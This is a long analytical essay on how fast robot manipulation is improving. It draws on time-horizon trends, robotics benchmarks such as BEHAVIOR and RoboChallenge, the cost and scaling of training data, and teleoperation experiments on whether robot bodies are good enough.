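Computer use is an encouraging precedent for robotics because its horizon grew at a similar rate to the leading group's, despite being about two years behind. Its failures also resemble a robot's. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI systems look at a screen and move a mouse, more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate clicks, even when the plan was good. People took a median of about 112 seconds on those tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, so the systems were failing at short jobs that office workers find easy.

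METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that horizons could grow towards days or weeks within five years, even in fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes at the time. But OSWorld was almost its only example of such a field, and METR said it did not know whether others would catch up or stagnate. It also warned that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect quick progress.

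The study provides little evidence on manipulation. METR collected public scores for 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does short jobs. It assumed that a person would take as long to do each task as the recorded demonstrations did, but the study's text gives no horizon or doubling time for RLBench. METR listed task-by-task RLBench results among the data it still wanted, because it had not established that longer tasks were harder for the robots.

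### Why driving may be a poor guide

Tesla's self-driving software was the only system in METR's main comparison that moved a real machine, so people may be tempted to apply its slow rate of improvement to robots. METR calculated that rate from disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software, using data from a volunteer website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. It converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways.

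If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of *k* minutes between them, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to 50% when *t* = *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

The Tesla figure measures how long a system can continue one activity before something goes wrong, so it is closer to a measure of reliability than of skill. An hour of driving isn't harder than a minute of driving in the way that building a cabinet is harder than putting in one screw. If robots' reliability improves at the same rate, that would matter greatly for commercial use, but it wouldn't show how soon robots will learn more complicated jobs.

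Tesla's results may not be typical of self-driving cars. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its time horizon. Tesla owners may also switch the software on mainly where they expect it to work. Driving involves avoiding contact with objects, so progress in it is weak evidence of how fast robot hands are improving.

### From five minutes to eight hours

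The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Suppose robots can now complete half of five-minute tasks, and catching up means completing half of tasks that take an eight-hour working day. Eight hours is 96 times five minutes, and log₂ 96 is about 6.6, so the length of task robots can complete must double about 6.6 times.

At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, that takes 11 years, until late 2037. It takes just under four years at METR's original software rate of one doubling every seven months, and just over two years at the faster rate METR saw in 2024, one every four months. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

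| Current horizon | Doublings needed | 20 months each | 7 months each | 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.9 | 14.8 years | 5.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 minutes | 6.6 | 11.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 15 minutes | 5.0 | 8.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

The starting point and the rate are both assumptions. Five minutes is a generous estimate based on the best demonstrations, because Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about half the time on Holson's challenges, many of which take a person less than a minute. But the rate matters more. Raising the starting point from one minute to 15 shortens the wait by a little under half, while going from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens it by four-fifths.

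Growth this fast is plausible in itself. The software horizon grew 91-fold, almost the same increase, in the two years and eight months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The calculation also assumes a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. If the slope of METR's software curve applied to robots, an 80% success rate would require another 2.3 doublings. That would add almost four years at Tesla's rate and about nine months at the fastest rate. A 99% success rate would require 7.7 doublings beyond the 50% level, more than it takes to get from five minutes to eight hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons even for software, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

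### Faster runners

The clearest recent gains in robotics are in locomotion. The fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, according to Understanding AI. A year later in Beijing, the best time was 8.86 seconds. Robots at China's televised Spring Festival Gala walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs in 2025, but spun, jumped and did backflips in 2026.

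These results show how quickly robots can improve when engineers have a clear target and a simulator that models it well. They don't give a doubling time for manipulation, because a sprint involves no manipulation and is the same task every year. Running speed also has physical limits, and two more doublings would take a robot to about 100 miles an hour. By contrast, the length and variety of manual jobs robots can do have no obvious limit short of what people can do.

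### A household contest in simulation

The best repeated test of manipulation is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest that Stanford researchers organise. A simulated robot with wheels and two arms does household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams receive 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, and the organisers test the leading entries on room arrangements the teams haven't seen. An attempt is a full success if the robot meets every goal. The Q-score gives partial credit for the share of goals met.

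The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in both years and the system that came second in 2026.

| | 2025 winner | 2026 runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100, including the original 50 |
| Average length of a human demonstration | 397 seconds | 352 seconds |
| Time limit, relative to the demonstrations | 2 times | 1.5 times |
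| Full success on the hidden test | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| Q-score on the hidden test | 0.260 | 0.615 |

The rate of full success more than tripled in about eleven months, even though the robots had less time. He and colleagues used a model that predicts future video along with the robot's movements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported that another entry achieved 45.4% full success on the public version of the test and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks.

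The team that won in 2025 provides a fairer comparison, because it entered again and reported its results on the original 50 tasks separately. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's Q-score on those tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The team attributes the gain to longer training, demonstrations of the additional tasks, a better model and bug fixes. But it finished ninth, so other teams had improved much more.

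METR's shortcut for benchmarks with only an overall score gives rough time horizons for the contest results. If every task had the average length and success fell with task length as steeply as it does for software, the 2025 winner would have had a horizon of about 42 seconds and the 2026 runner-up just under four minutes. That is 2.5 doublings in eleven months, or one every four to five months. If success fell twice as steeply, the doubling time would be nine or ten months, still much faster than Tesla's.

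This estimate is based on only two data points, and the tasks changed between them. The task times come from people operating a robot remotely, which is slower than working by hand. If people had been timed using their own hands, the horizon would be shorter than four minutes. The robots had also seen 200 demonstrations of each task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would do on new tasks.

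A simulation can also pause while a robot computes its next action. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow one second of computing for each step, and 30 steps make up one simulated second, so a robot can run up to 30 times slower than real time.

This benefits general-purpose AI models, which have recently produced some of the largest gains. Larchenko and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of 14 tasks on which their own model was weak. It practised in the simulator and wrote instructions for itself, and the average Q-score rose from 0.108 to 0.639. The researchers had got this approach working only a day or two before the deadline. However, an attempt cost tens of dollars and ran about 17 times slower than real time, which would be too slow for cooking with a real frying pan.

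Something similar has happened on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that changes object positions and instructions. *HexaShell* (2026) lists 53% for the best vision-language-action model on the leaderboard and 94% to 99% for systems directed by language models, although each group of researchers tested a different set of tasks. This fits the view that progress in general AI will speed up robotics. The gap also makes old trends less useful, because one new language model can raise scores more than a year of work on robot training does.

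### Real arms on a fixed set of tasks

RoboChallenge, a service launched in October 2025, is the closest equivalent for real robots to BEHAVIOR, which tests simulated ones. Developers control its robot arms over the internet. Its first test, Table30, has 30 jobs on or around a table, such as opening a drawer. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *RoboChallenge* that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 43% of the time when they trained a separate version for each task. A single version covering many tasks succeeded 18% of the time.

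By May 2026, the best model succeeded about 60% of the time, according to the *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026). Generalist models improved faster. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes one that reached 45% in June 2026, eight months after an earlier generalist scored 18%. Student volunteers had trained the earlier model, so some of the improvement may reflect more expert training. Progress was also uneven, as the leading model succeeded 85% of the time at simple picking but only 13.3% of the time at handling soft objects (Chen, 2026).

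The 2026 paper behind the strong BEHAVIOR entry includes a real-robot comparison with π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025. On 12 tabletop tasks, the newer model succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 27% for π0.5. The researchers chose the tasks and ran both models themselves.

Given these gains, 20 months seems too long a doubling time for short tasks that robots have practised. A rate closer to software's seems more likely for now. But the evidence covers about a year, when investment was unusually high and many teams were working on the same public tests. It doesn't show that robots will keep improving this quickly on jobs that last hours. Reliability may also improve more slowly than skill, as may have happened in driving.

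### Why there is no long record

*ManipulationNet* (2026), a proposal for a permanent test of real-world manipulation, cites several earlier robotics contests, including RoboCup@Home for household robots and RoboCup@Work for factory robots. Each contest used its own tasks, robots and rules, so nobody can combine their scores into a single trend.

Newer tests have not lasted long either. RoboChallenge opened a second set of tasks in April 2026, six months after the first. If developers move to it, the original series will be too short to show a long-run trend. Organisers have good reason to replace a test when all the scores are above 90%, because, as NVIDIA points out, it can no longer separate good models from better ones. A long record would need enough easy and difficult tasks that some remain informative as models improve.

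RoboArena's rankings can't provide a long record either. *RoboArena* (2025) explains that its judges choose their own tasks. A model's rise in the rankings therefore doesn't show whether its success rate went from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%.

Companies' own tests do not show how fast robots are improving. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Figure reported that its robots succeeded in 56% of attempts at whole tasks in 30 homes that were new to them. The test was demanding, and Figure counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. But we cannot calculate a rate of improvement without an earlier result on the same tasks.

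Real robots are also hard to test consistently. Yakefu and colleagues found that the same model's success rate on the same task could change between 0% and 100% from one test to another, partly because of where people put the objects. Testers who had developed the model learned which positions suited it and favoured them. RoboChallenge now overlays a photograph on the live camera picture so that testers can recreate each starting scene. RoboChallenge still can't verify which model a developer is running, or whether a person is secretly helping.

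One partial solution is to rerun old models on new tests, as NVIDIA has done in simulation with its RoboLab benchmark. In one group of 420 attempts, Physical Intelligence's original π0 succeeded 27 times and its successor π0-FAST 98 times. NVIDIA says RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which suggests that simulation can at least rank models correctly. But a doubling of success in simulation might not mean a doubling on real machines.

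A trustworthy record of manipulation would need at least the following:

- The tasks stay the same for years and range from a few seconds to a full working day. The organisers keep most of them secret so that developers can't train on them.
- People do every task with their own hands, which makes the times comparable with METR's.
- Old and new models run on the same robots. A separate series lets developers bring new hardware, to show how much better bodies contribute.
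- Independent testers set up the scenes, count every attempt, and record the robot's speed and any human help.

Nobody has built such a test because of the expense. Larchenko and colleagues could test their model on 1,000 simulated attempts in about 20 hours, for roughly $300. A real robot working at a quarter of human speed would need 400 hours for 1,000 attempts at a job that takes a person six minutes, not counting time to tidy up between attempts. At the same speed, just ten attempts at an eight-hour job would take 320 hours, so the test would become more expensive as robots became able to do longer jobs.

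## Whether robots can get enough training data

Robots have recently improved quickly at tasks that developers had demonstrated to them many times. A general-purpose robot would have to do thousands of tasks in places it has never seen, and nobody can demonstrate every combination of task and place. How soon companies can build one depends partly on how much training data it needs and how quickly they can collect it.

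Language models had a head start because people had already written trillions of words online for other reasons. Developers also don't need to label this text, because they can hide the next word of a sentence and check the model's guess against it. A robot needs examples that pair what it sensed with the movement that followed, and manual work leaves no such record. When someone makes a bed, nobody records the angles of their joints or how hard they pull the sheet. Ars Technica notes that robot models have no easy source of good data on how people handle objects. Robots also differ from one another, so the joint angles that lift a cup with one robot's arm may knock it over with another's.

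### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Science Robotics, 2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg measures the shortage of training data in years. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset reported by then held about one year of robot experience and took a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model uses would take about 100,000 years.

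Goldberg credits the first figure to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and each token is three-quarters of a word, it trains on 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years, to read them all. Images would add to that time.

The arithmetic is correct, but time is a questionable unit because human reading speed has nothing to do with how a model learns. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour. A typical two-armed research robot records 20 numbers describing its movement ten times a second, or 720,000 an hour, as well as its camera images. Counting tokens and movement numbers instead of hours would make an hour of robot data equal to 36 hours of reading and shrink the gap to under 3,000 years. But this count gives the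 movement data too much weight, because most of the numbers barely change from one tenth of a second to the next.

The size of the gap also depends on the language model chosen for comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,700 years of reading, and businesses could already use it for jobs such as writing advertisements. A robot model may need even less data if it starts from a vision-language model that has already learned what cups and kitchens are.

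The biggest problem with counting hours is that it ignores variety. Goldberg acknowledges that thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but that most of what they do is too repetitive to train a general model.

Collection has also sped up since Goldberg wrote. Generalist reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had over 500,000 hours, or 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about 1,700 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. If it doubled its weekly output every year, it would get there in the eleventh year. However, Goldberg's definition would exclude most of this data, because he requires video paired with a robot's motion commands and Generalist pretrains on recordings of people.

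Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon. In the meantime, he wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data as they work. He has a stake in this debate because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting robots built this way. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to combine the two.

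### Five sources of data

Reliable prices for robot data are scarce, but wages allow a rough estimate. If a person who collects data costs $30 an hour and spends half the working day recording and the other half setting up and tidying, each recorded hour costs $60 in wages.

Teleoperation produces the most complete record, including camera images, the position of every joint and the exact commands that moved the robot. It does not usually capture touch, and operators who can't feel the object tend to move slowly. Every operator also needs a robot. If a $20,000 set of arms and cameras lasts for 2,000 recorded hours, it adds $10 to the cost of each hour. Humanoids cost more, and *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a humanoid model, calls real humanoid data costly and slow to collect at scale. Toyota's research institute gathered 468 hours on nine robot stations over several years.

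Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. The person holds a device with two fingers and a camera, and software works out from the video how the device moved. The person feels the object through the tool and can work at a more natural speed, which Generalist gives as one reason its robots are fast. Generalist's own version, a pair of wearable pincers, has produced the largest known dataset of this kind. The recordings lack a robot's motor commands, and a robot arm may be unable to follow the same path. Tracking can also fail. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) collected all its demonstrations with such grippers and had to discard about a tenth of the recordings. It avoided tasks like opening drawers, because a large moving object can fill the camera's view and cause the software to register the gripper as still.

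Ordinary video costs almost nothing to collect because people have already recorded it. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of footage, so even if all of it showed manual work, it would fill only a third of the data gap he estimates. Software can roughly track hands in a video, but it can't yet recover the precise movement of each finger in three dimensions, and video doesn't record forces. Skild's robot attempts a new job after watching one video, which suggests that footage can at least teach a capable model the order of the steps.

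A simulator records everything, including forces, because it calculates them, but it lacks accuracy. The computing is cheap. The household-contest team spent about $300 on 1,000 simulated attempts, or two to three dollars per simulated hour if each attempt lasted six to nine minutes. People who give demonstrations inside a simulator still have to be paid.

Deployed robots record real work on customers' own objects, including failures. The customer pays for the robot's time, so the developer's main extra costs are storage and remote help. If a remote worker controls the robot 3.6% of the time, as at Ultra, that help costs about $1 an hour. Ambi has collected 22 years of data in four years, from more than 100 million parcels. This is far more than Goldberg's largest teleoperation dataset, but it averages about seven seconds per parcel, and the tasks are all closely related.

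| Source | Main thing missing | Rough cost per recorded hour | Largest dataset, or a large example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Touch and natural speed | $70 | About 1 year, as of August 2025 |
| Handheld or wearable grippers | Robot motor commands | $60 | Over 57 years (Generalist) |
| Existing video of people | Forces and exact finger positions | Almost nothing, before processing | About 35,000 years of YouTube, on all subjects |
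| Simulation | Accurate contact | $2 to $3 in computing | No fixed limit; the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest supplied about 1,200 hours of demonstrations |
| Deployed robots | Variety | About $1 for remote help | 22 years (Ambi) |

At $60 an hour, 100,000 years of handheld recordings would cost about $53 billion and occupy nearly 900,000 full-time workers for a year. The cost is enormous but conceivable, at a little over half of what investors put into robotics and related AI in 2026. The stronger reason to doubt such a plan is that nobody knows whether handheld recordings would be good enough, or whether a robot needs anywhere near that much data.

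### Why simulation works better for walking than for handling

Simulation has worked very well for locomotion. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one control model on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and four- and six-legged robots. The model then controlled real robots without further training.

A walking robot mostly touches one thing, the ground, which is usually hard and doesn't move. Engineers know the weight of each leg and the strength of each motor because they designed them. They can account for what they don't know by varying the training conditions at random, using slippery floors, rough floors and slightly heavier legs until the robot copes with all of them. A cautious gait works on most surfaces, and if a foot slides a little, the next step can correct the error.

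Gripping leaves less room for error. Suppose a robot holds a glass between two fingers. Each finger presses with force *N*, and friction stops the glass from sliding down. With a friction coefficient *μ*, the two fingers can support a weight of up to 2*μN*, so holding a glass of weight *W* requires

*N* ≥ *W* / (2*μ*)

A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If it is dry and the coefficient of friction, *μ*, is 0.5, a robot holding it between two fingers must press with at least 3 newtons per finger. If it is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 7.5 newtons. A robot that learned in a simulator to squeeze dry glasses with 4 newtons per finger would drop the wet one.

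Small errors in position also matter. If a rubber fingertip pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression, a half-millimetre error changes the grip force by 5 newtons, which is more than the total needed to hold the dry glass. Goldberg writes that an inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Random variation in simulation helps less with handling objects than with walking. A robot could grip every glass hard enough to hold the wettest one, but the same grip would crush a crisp. The robot has to detect what it is holding and adjust its grip, so the simulator must also reproduce the visual or tactile signs of a slip.

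Soft objects are also difficult to simulate. Six numbers describe where a rigid block is and which way it faces. A shirt can bend almost anywhere, so a simulator has to approximate it with hundreds or thousands of connected points. If a simulated fold forms two centimetres from where a real one would, the robot's next grasp is in the wrong place, and the errors build up over the rest of the job. According to Goldberg, researchers agree that physically accurate simulation of manipulation is still a grand challenge.

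Simulators remain useful for testing models and for practising with rigid objects whose exact friction doesn't matter much. They may also become an easy way to tell a robot what to do. Generalist reported in August 2026 that its real robot could copy some tasks from one simulated demonstration, although the model's pretraining included no simulated data. In that case, the robot gets the task from the simulator, but the model learns about friction and contact from real-world data.

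### What more data buys

Developers of language models can estimate how much a larger training set will help, because prediction error falls along a regular curve called a power law. Robotics researchers have looked for similar laws. How to interpret their results depends on whether they measured the accuracy of the model's predictions or how well the robot did its tasks.

Generalist's law for GEN-0 concerns predictions. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained each one further on particular tasks, and compared the movements the model predicted with those a person had made. The error *L* followed

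*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*

where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and *D*c and *α* are constants fitted to the results. The benefit also depended on the size of the model. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion continued. In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining raised success rates too, but Generalist fitted no law to them.

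The 2024 study with handheld grippers measured how well robots performed tasks. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real arm. In one task, the robot picked up a computer mouse and placed it on a mouse pad. In the other, it picked up a bottle, tilted it over a mug as if pouring, and set it down on a coaster. Testers, who didn't know which model they were watching, gave each step up to three points and converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. All the tests in this experiment used new surroundings and new objects.

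| Training places, each with its own object | Mouse score | Pouring score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

If *S* is the score and *N* is the number of training places, power laws fitted to the results are approximately

- 1 − *S* = 1.26 × *N*^−0.68 for the mouse
- 1 − *S* = 1.07 × *N*^−0.58 for pouring

Doubling the number of places therefore removes 38% of the remaining shortfall on the mouse task and 33% on pouring. Removing 90% of the shortfall takes about 29 times as many places for the mouse task and 54 times as many for pouring. The researchers predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 places to reach a score of 0.99. They recommend 50 demonstrations in each place, which comes to about 60,000 demonstrations for one short skill.

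That prediction extends a line through six data points to 37 times the largest number of places the researchers tried, so it could be far off. The score is also a more lenient measure than a success rate. When they trained new models on 32 places, the pouring model scored 0.92 but succeeded 85% of the time.

The study found that adding demonstrations in the same places with the same objects soon stops helping. When the training data covered 16 places and 64 objects, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. Varied data was quick to collect. Four people spent one afternoon collecting data in 32 places for each of two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and the resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. If the afternoon lasted five hours, wages at $30 an hour would total $600.

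The study also gives a reason to be careful with Generalist's law. The researchers compared two ways of adapting a vision model to the pouring task. One had a lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006), but its robot scored 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the other. A model can match a person's movements closely on average and still go wrong at the moment when the bottle reaches the mug. Prediction error tracked performance well in some of the experiments, so it is useful during development, but it is not a reliable way to forecast what robots will be able to do.

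More data explains only part of the recent progress. On Generalist's own tests, average success was 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. The company's dataset nearly doubled between the two models, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If failures had fallen with data as steeply as the shortfall did on the mouse task, they would have dropped only to about 24%. The comparison is loose because the measures differ, but most of the improvement probably came from something other than more data. Generalist credits reinforcement learning, better pretraining and changes to how the model runs, as well as data. Better methods can make up for scarce data, which is encouraging for the pace of progress, but forecasters can't predict success rates from dataset growth alone.

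### The Toyota comparison

Companies that train robots on many tasks assume that experience with one task helps with others. The most careful public test of this assumption is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, a third of them its own and the rest from public datasets. It then fine-tuned the model on one task at a time and compared it with models of the same design trained only on that task.

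The team ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The tasks ranged from placing a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple. In the real trials, the testers didn't know which model they were watching, and the order was random. An image laid over the camera view helped them return the objects to the same positions for each model.

Over all tasks combined, the pretrained models did better than the single-task models, and matched them with a third to a fifth of the data for the new task. On one real-world task, setting a breakfast table, the single-task model never succeeded, and the pretrained model outperformed it with 15% of the demonstrations. Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. In simulation, the pretrained model was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when factors such as the lighting,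 colours and camera positions changed.

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model lost its advantage. It could attempt many tasks, but it did not consistently outperform the single-task models and was sometimes worse on real robots. The team suspects that the model's small language component made it bad at following instructions, and saw early signs that larger vision-language-action models do better.

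The team also varied the amount of pretraining data and tested the resulting models on five new tasks in simulation. Performance rose steadily with more data. The team measured how much of each task the robot completed, because full successes were too rare to compare. They did not fit a power law to the results. Extra pretraining helped most when the robot had few demonstrations of the new task.

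The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be reporting noise. It ran 50 attempts for each real task and condition, enough to estimate a success rate near 50% only to within about 14 percentage points either way. Many published comparisons use fewer. The team also disclosed that it had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. It discovered the error after the trials, and repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions but had worsened the pretrained model's performance when conditions changed.

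These results support the optimists' claim that skills transfer between tasks, but the benefit is modest. Needing only a third or a fifth as many demonstrations helps a company that trains robots, but it does not produce a robot that can start work in an unfamiliar kitchen. The reduction may grow with more pretraining data, since Toyota's pretraining set was about 300 times smaller than Generalist's. Generalist's figure of one hour of robot data per task suggests that it does, though the figure comes from the company itself.

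Tests in unfamiliar homes better reflect what a buyer would want from a robot. Figure's robots succeeded 56% of the time in 30 new homes, compared with 90% in the handheld-gripper study, but their jobs were longer. A job with five or six steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, would succeed between 53% and 59% of the time, so the two results could reflect similar skill. If so, more varied training data would help with each step, but the robots would also need to get better at noticing and fixing their mistakes.

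### What 10,000 robots would collect

A large fleet of working robots would collect training data on a much larger scale. The amount would depend on how long the robots work each day.

| Working pattern | Hours of data a year | Equivalent in years | Time to collect 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours a day, 250 days | 20 million | 2,300 | 44 years |
| 20 hours a day, every day | 73 million | 8,300 | 12 years |
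| 24 hours a day, every day | 88 million | 10,000 | 10 years |

Even the single-shift fleet would collect 40 times as much data in one year as Generalist's April 2026 dataset contains. In about nine months, it would record more than the 1,700 years a person would need to read GPT-3's training text. Much of the data would be of little use, because today's robots are slow and their work is repetitive. But if only 1% of the 20-hour fleet's recordings were new and useful, that would still be 730,000 hours a year.

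Processing all this data would be difficult, because the 20-hour fleet would record almost 23 years of experience per day, and in November 2025 Generalist could train on 6.85 years per day. A developer could buy more computers, but it would probably do better to discard most of the routine successes and keep the failures, the remote corrections and anything unusual.

Where the robots work may matter more than how many hours they record. Ten thousand robots in ten warehouses would record an enormous amount of data, but from only ten places. If each robot worked in a different home instead, the fleet would encounter many different tasks and over eight times as many places as the mouse task was predicted to need for a score of 0.99. But robots are furthest from being reliable enough to sell for use in homes, and the start-ups that train general models have commercial fleets of hundreds of robots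 at most. For the next few years, most of the varied data will therefore have to come from people paid to collect it with grippers and cameras.

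## Whether robot bodies are good enough

More training data won't help a robot whose fingers break or whose motors overheat. Cotra blames mainly software for the limits of today's humanoids, while Lee blames their bodies too. Teleoperation offers a partial test of which view is right.

The test is more informative when the operator succeeds, because the robot's body must be good enough to do the job at that speed. If the operator fails or is very slow, the cause could be the body or the interface (the cameras, controls and network between operator and robot). Researchers can partly separate these causes by repeating the test on the same robot with a different interface.

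### By hand and by remote control

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten household tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice. They did each task 40 times by hand and 40 times through each of four interfaces to a pair of robot arms. They succeeded 99% of the time by hand and 77% of the time with a virtual-reality headset. Success was 82% with a pair of small "leader" arms whose movements the robot copies, and 90% with leader arms that push back when the robot touches something. The researchers' own interface, which also resists movements that a trained model predicts will end in failure, raised success to 98.5%.

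The robot arms could therefore do almost all of this work, and the interface caused most of the failures. But even with the best interface, the tasks took six times as long as by hand.

In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) had two people control a Unitree G1, a common Chinese humanoid, on a building site. The robot carried a trowel to a bin every time, but failed one time in five to paint a sheet of paper with a roller, mainly because it gripped the roller badly. The researchers had chosen tasks within the robot's limits on weight and grip.

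In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants used the same instrument by hand and through a robot in an eye-surgery simulator. Everyone reached all the targets without injuring the simulated eye in both conditions, but the robot took three times as long. A speed limit in the robot's settings restricted some of the movement, and participants were still getting faster after four trials.

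The best result comes from a robot maker. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (Astribot Team, 2025) reports timed tests of people operating the company's robot, which has two arms, simple grippers and a wheeled base. An expert operator was 28% to 41% slower than a person working by hand, while a non-expert took about twice as long.

| Task | By hand | Through the robot | Times slower | Source |
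|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move nine items on a table (expert) | 8.4 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 1.3 | Astribot Team |
| Sort four items into two drawers (expert) | 7.1 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 1.4 | Astribot Team |
| Reach five targets in a simulated eye | Not comparable | Not comparable | 3 | Hoxha and colleagues |
| Paint a sheet of paper | 47 seconds | 149 seconds | 3.2 | Ali Pour and colleagues |
| Ten household tasks, best interface | 137 seconds | 844 seconds | 6.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
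| Ten household tasks, headset | 137 seconds | 1,465 seconds | 10.7 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Carry a tool four metres | 4 seconds | 72 seconds | 18 | Ali Pour and colleagues |

Astribot's test shows that a robot's arms can move at close to human speed when the work is pinching things and putting them down, though the two jobs were simple and the company ran the test itself. The humanoid did worst on the task that required it to walk and reposition itself.

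### Why remote-controlled labour is rare

Low-paid remote operators still do little manual work through robots, and slowness explains much of this. Suppose an operator costs *w* dollars an hour, the robot costs *r* dollars an hour, and the work takes *s* times as long as it would by hand. Getting an hour's worth of human work done then costs

*s* × (*w* + *r*)

If the operator earns $5 an hour and a $30,000 robot lasts 5,000 working hours, *w* + *r* is $11. At Astribot's slowdown of 1.3, an hour's worth of work costs about $14, well below a local wage of $30. At the slowdown of 6.2 that Zhou and colleagues measured with their best interface, it costs $68. Remote labour would be cheaper than local labour only if the robot took less than 2.7 times as long as a person. With an unpaid operator, the limit would be five times as long.

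Part of the slowness that makes remote labour uneconomic comes from human control, and would disappear if software ran the robot.

Delay is one example. Astribot's robot responds to a command in about 20 milliseconds, but the picture in the operator's headset is about 100 milliseconds old. If the robot's hand is moving at half a metre a second, the operator sees it five centimetres behind its real position. To keep that error within one centimetre, the operator has to slow the hand to 10 centimetres a second, or to about 3 if a long-distance connection adds another 200 milliseconds. A computer inside the robot doesn't have the long-distance delay.

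Results from folding cloth suggest that the difference is large. Dyna's autonomous robots fold napkins at about 60% of human speed, while operators using the best of Zhou's interfaces folded a towel at one-seventh of human speed. The robots and cloths were different, but the robot's body probably isn't the main reason for the slower result.

Slow teleoperation also makes training data slow to collect. *HuMI* (2026) reports that in 15 minutes, experienced users recorded 60 usable demonstrations of drawing a sword from its sheath when they worked without a robot, and 18 when they controlled a humanoid.

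### Hands and touch

The most common robot hand is still the gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells more than 1,000 varieties. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed, human-like fingers, but Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made such fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Musk partly blamed the hands for his latest delay to Optimus, which suggests that the problem remains.

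Touch is harder to judge because cameras can replace some of it. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes a hand with partly soft fingers that an operator controlled by sight alone. The operator attempted ten kinds of grasp 20 times each, and every kind succeeded at least 80% of the time. A grasp counted as successful if the object stayed in place when the hand turned through 90 degrees. Holding an object this way is much easier than using it as a tool, and dropping one object in five would be unacceptable at work.

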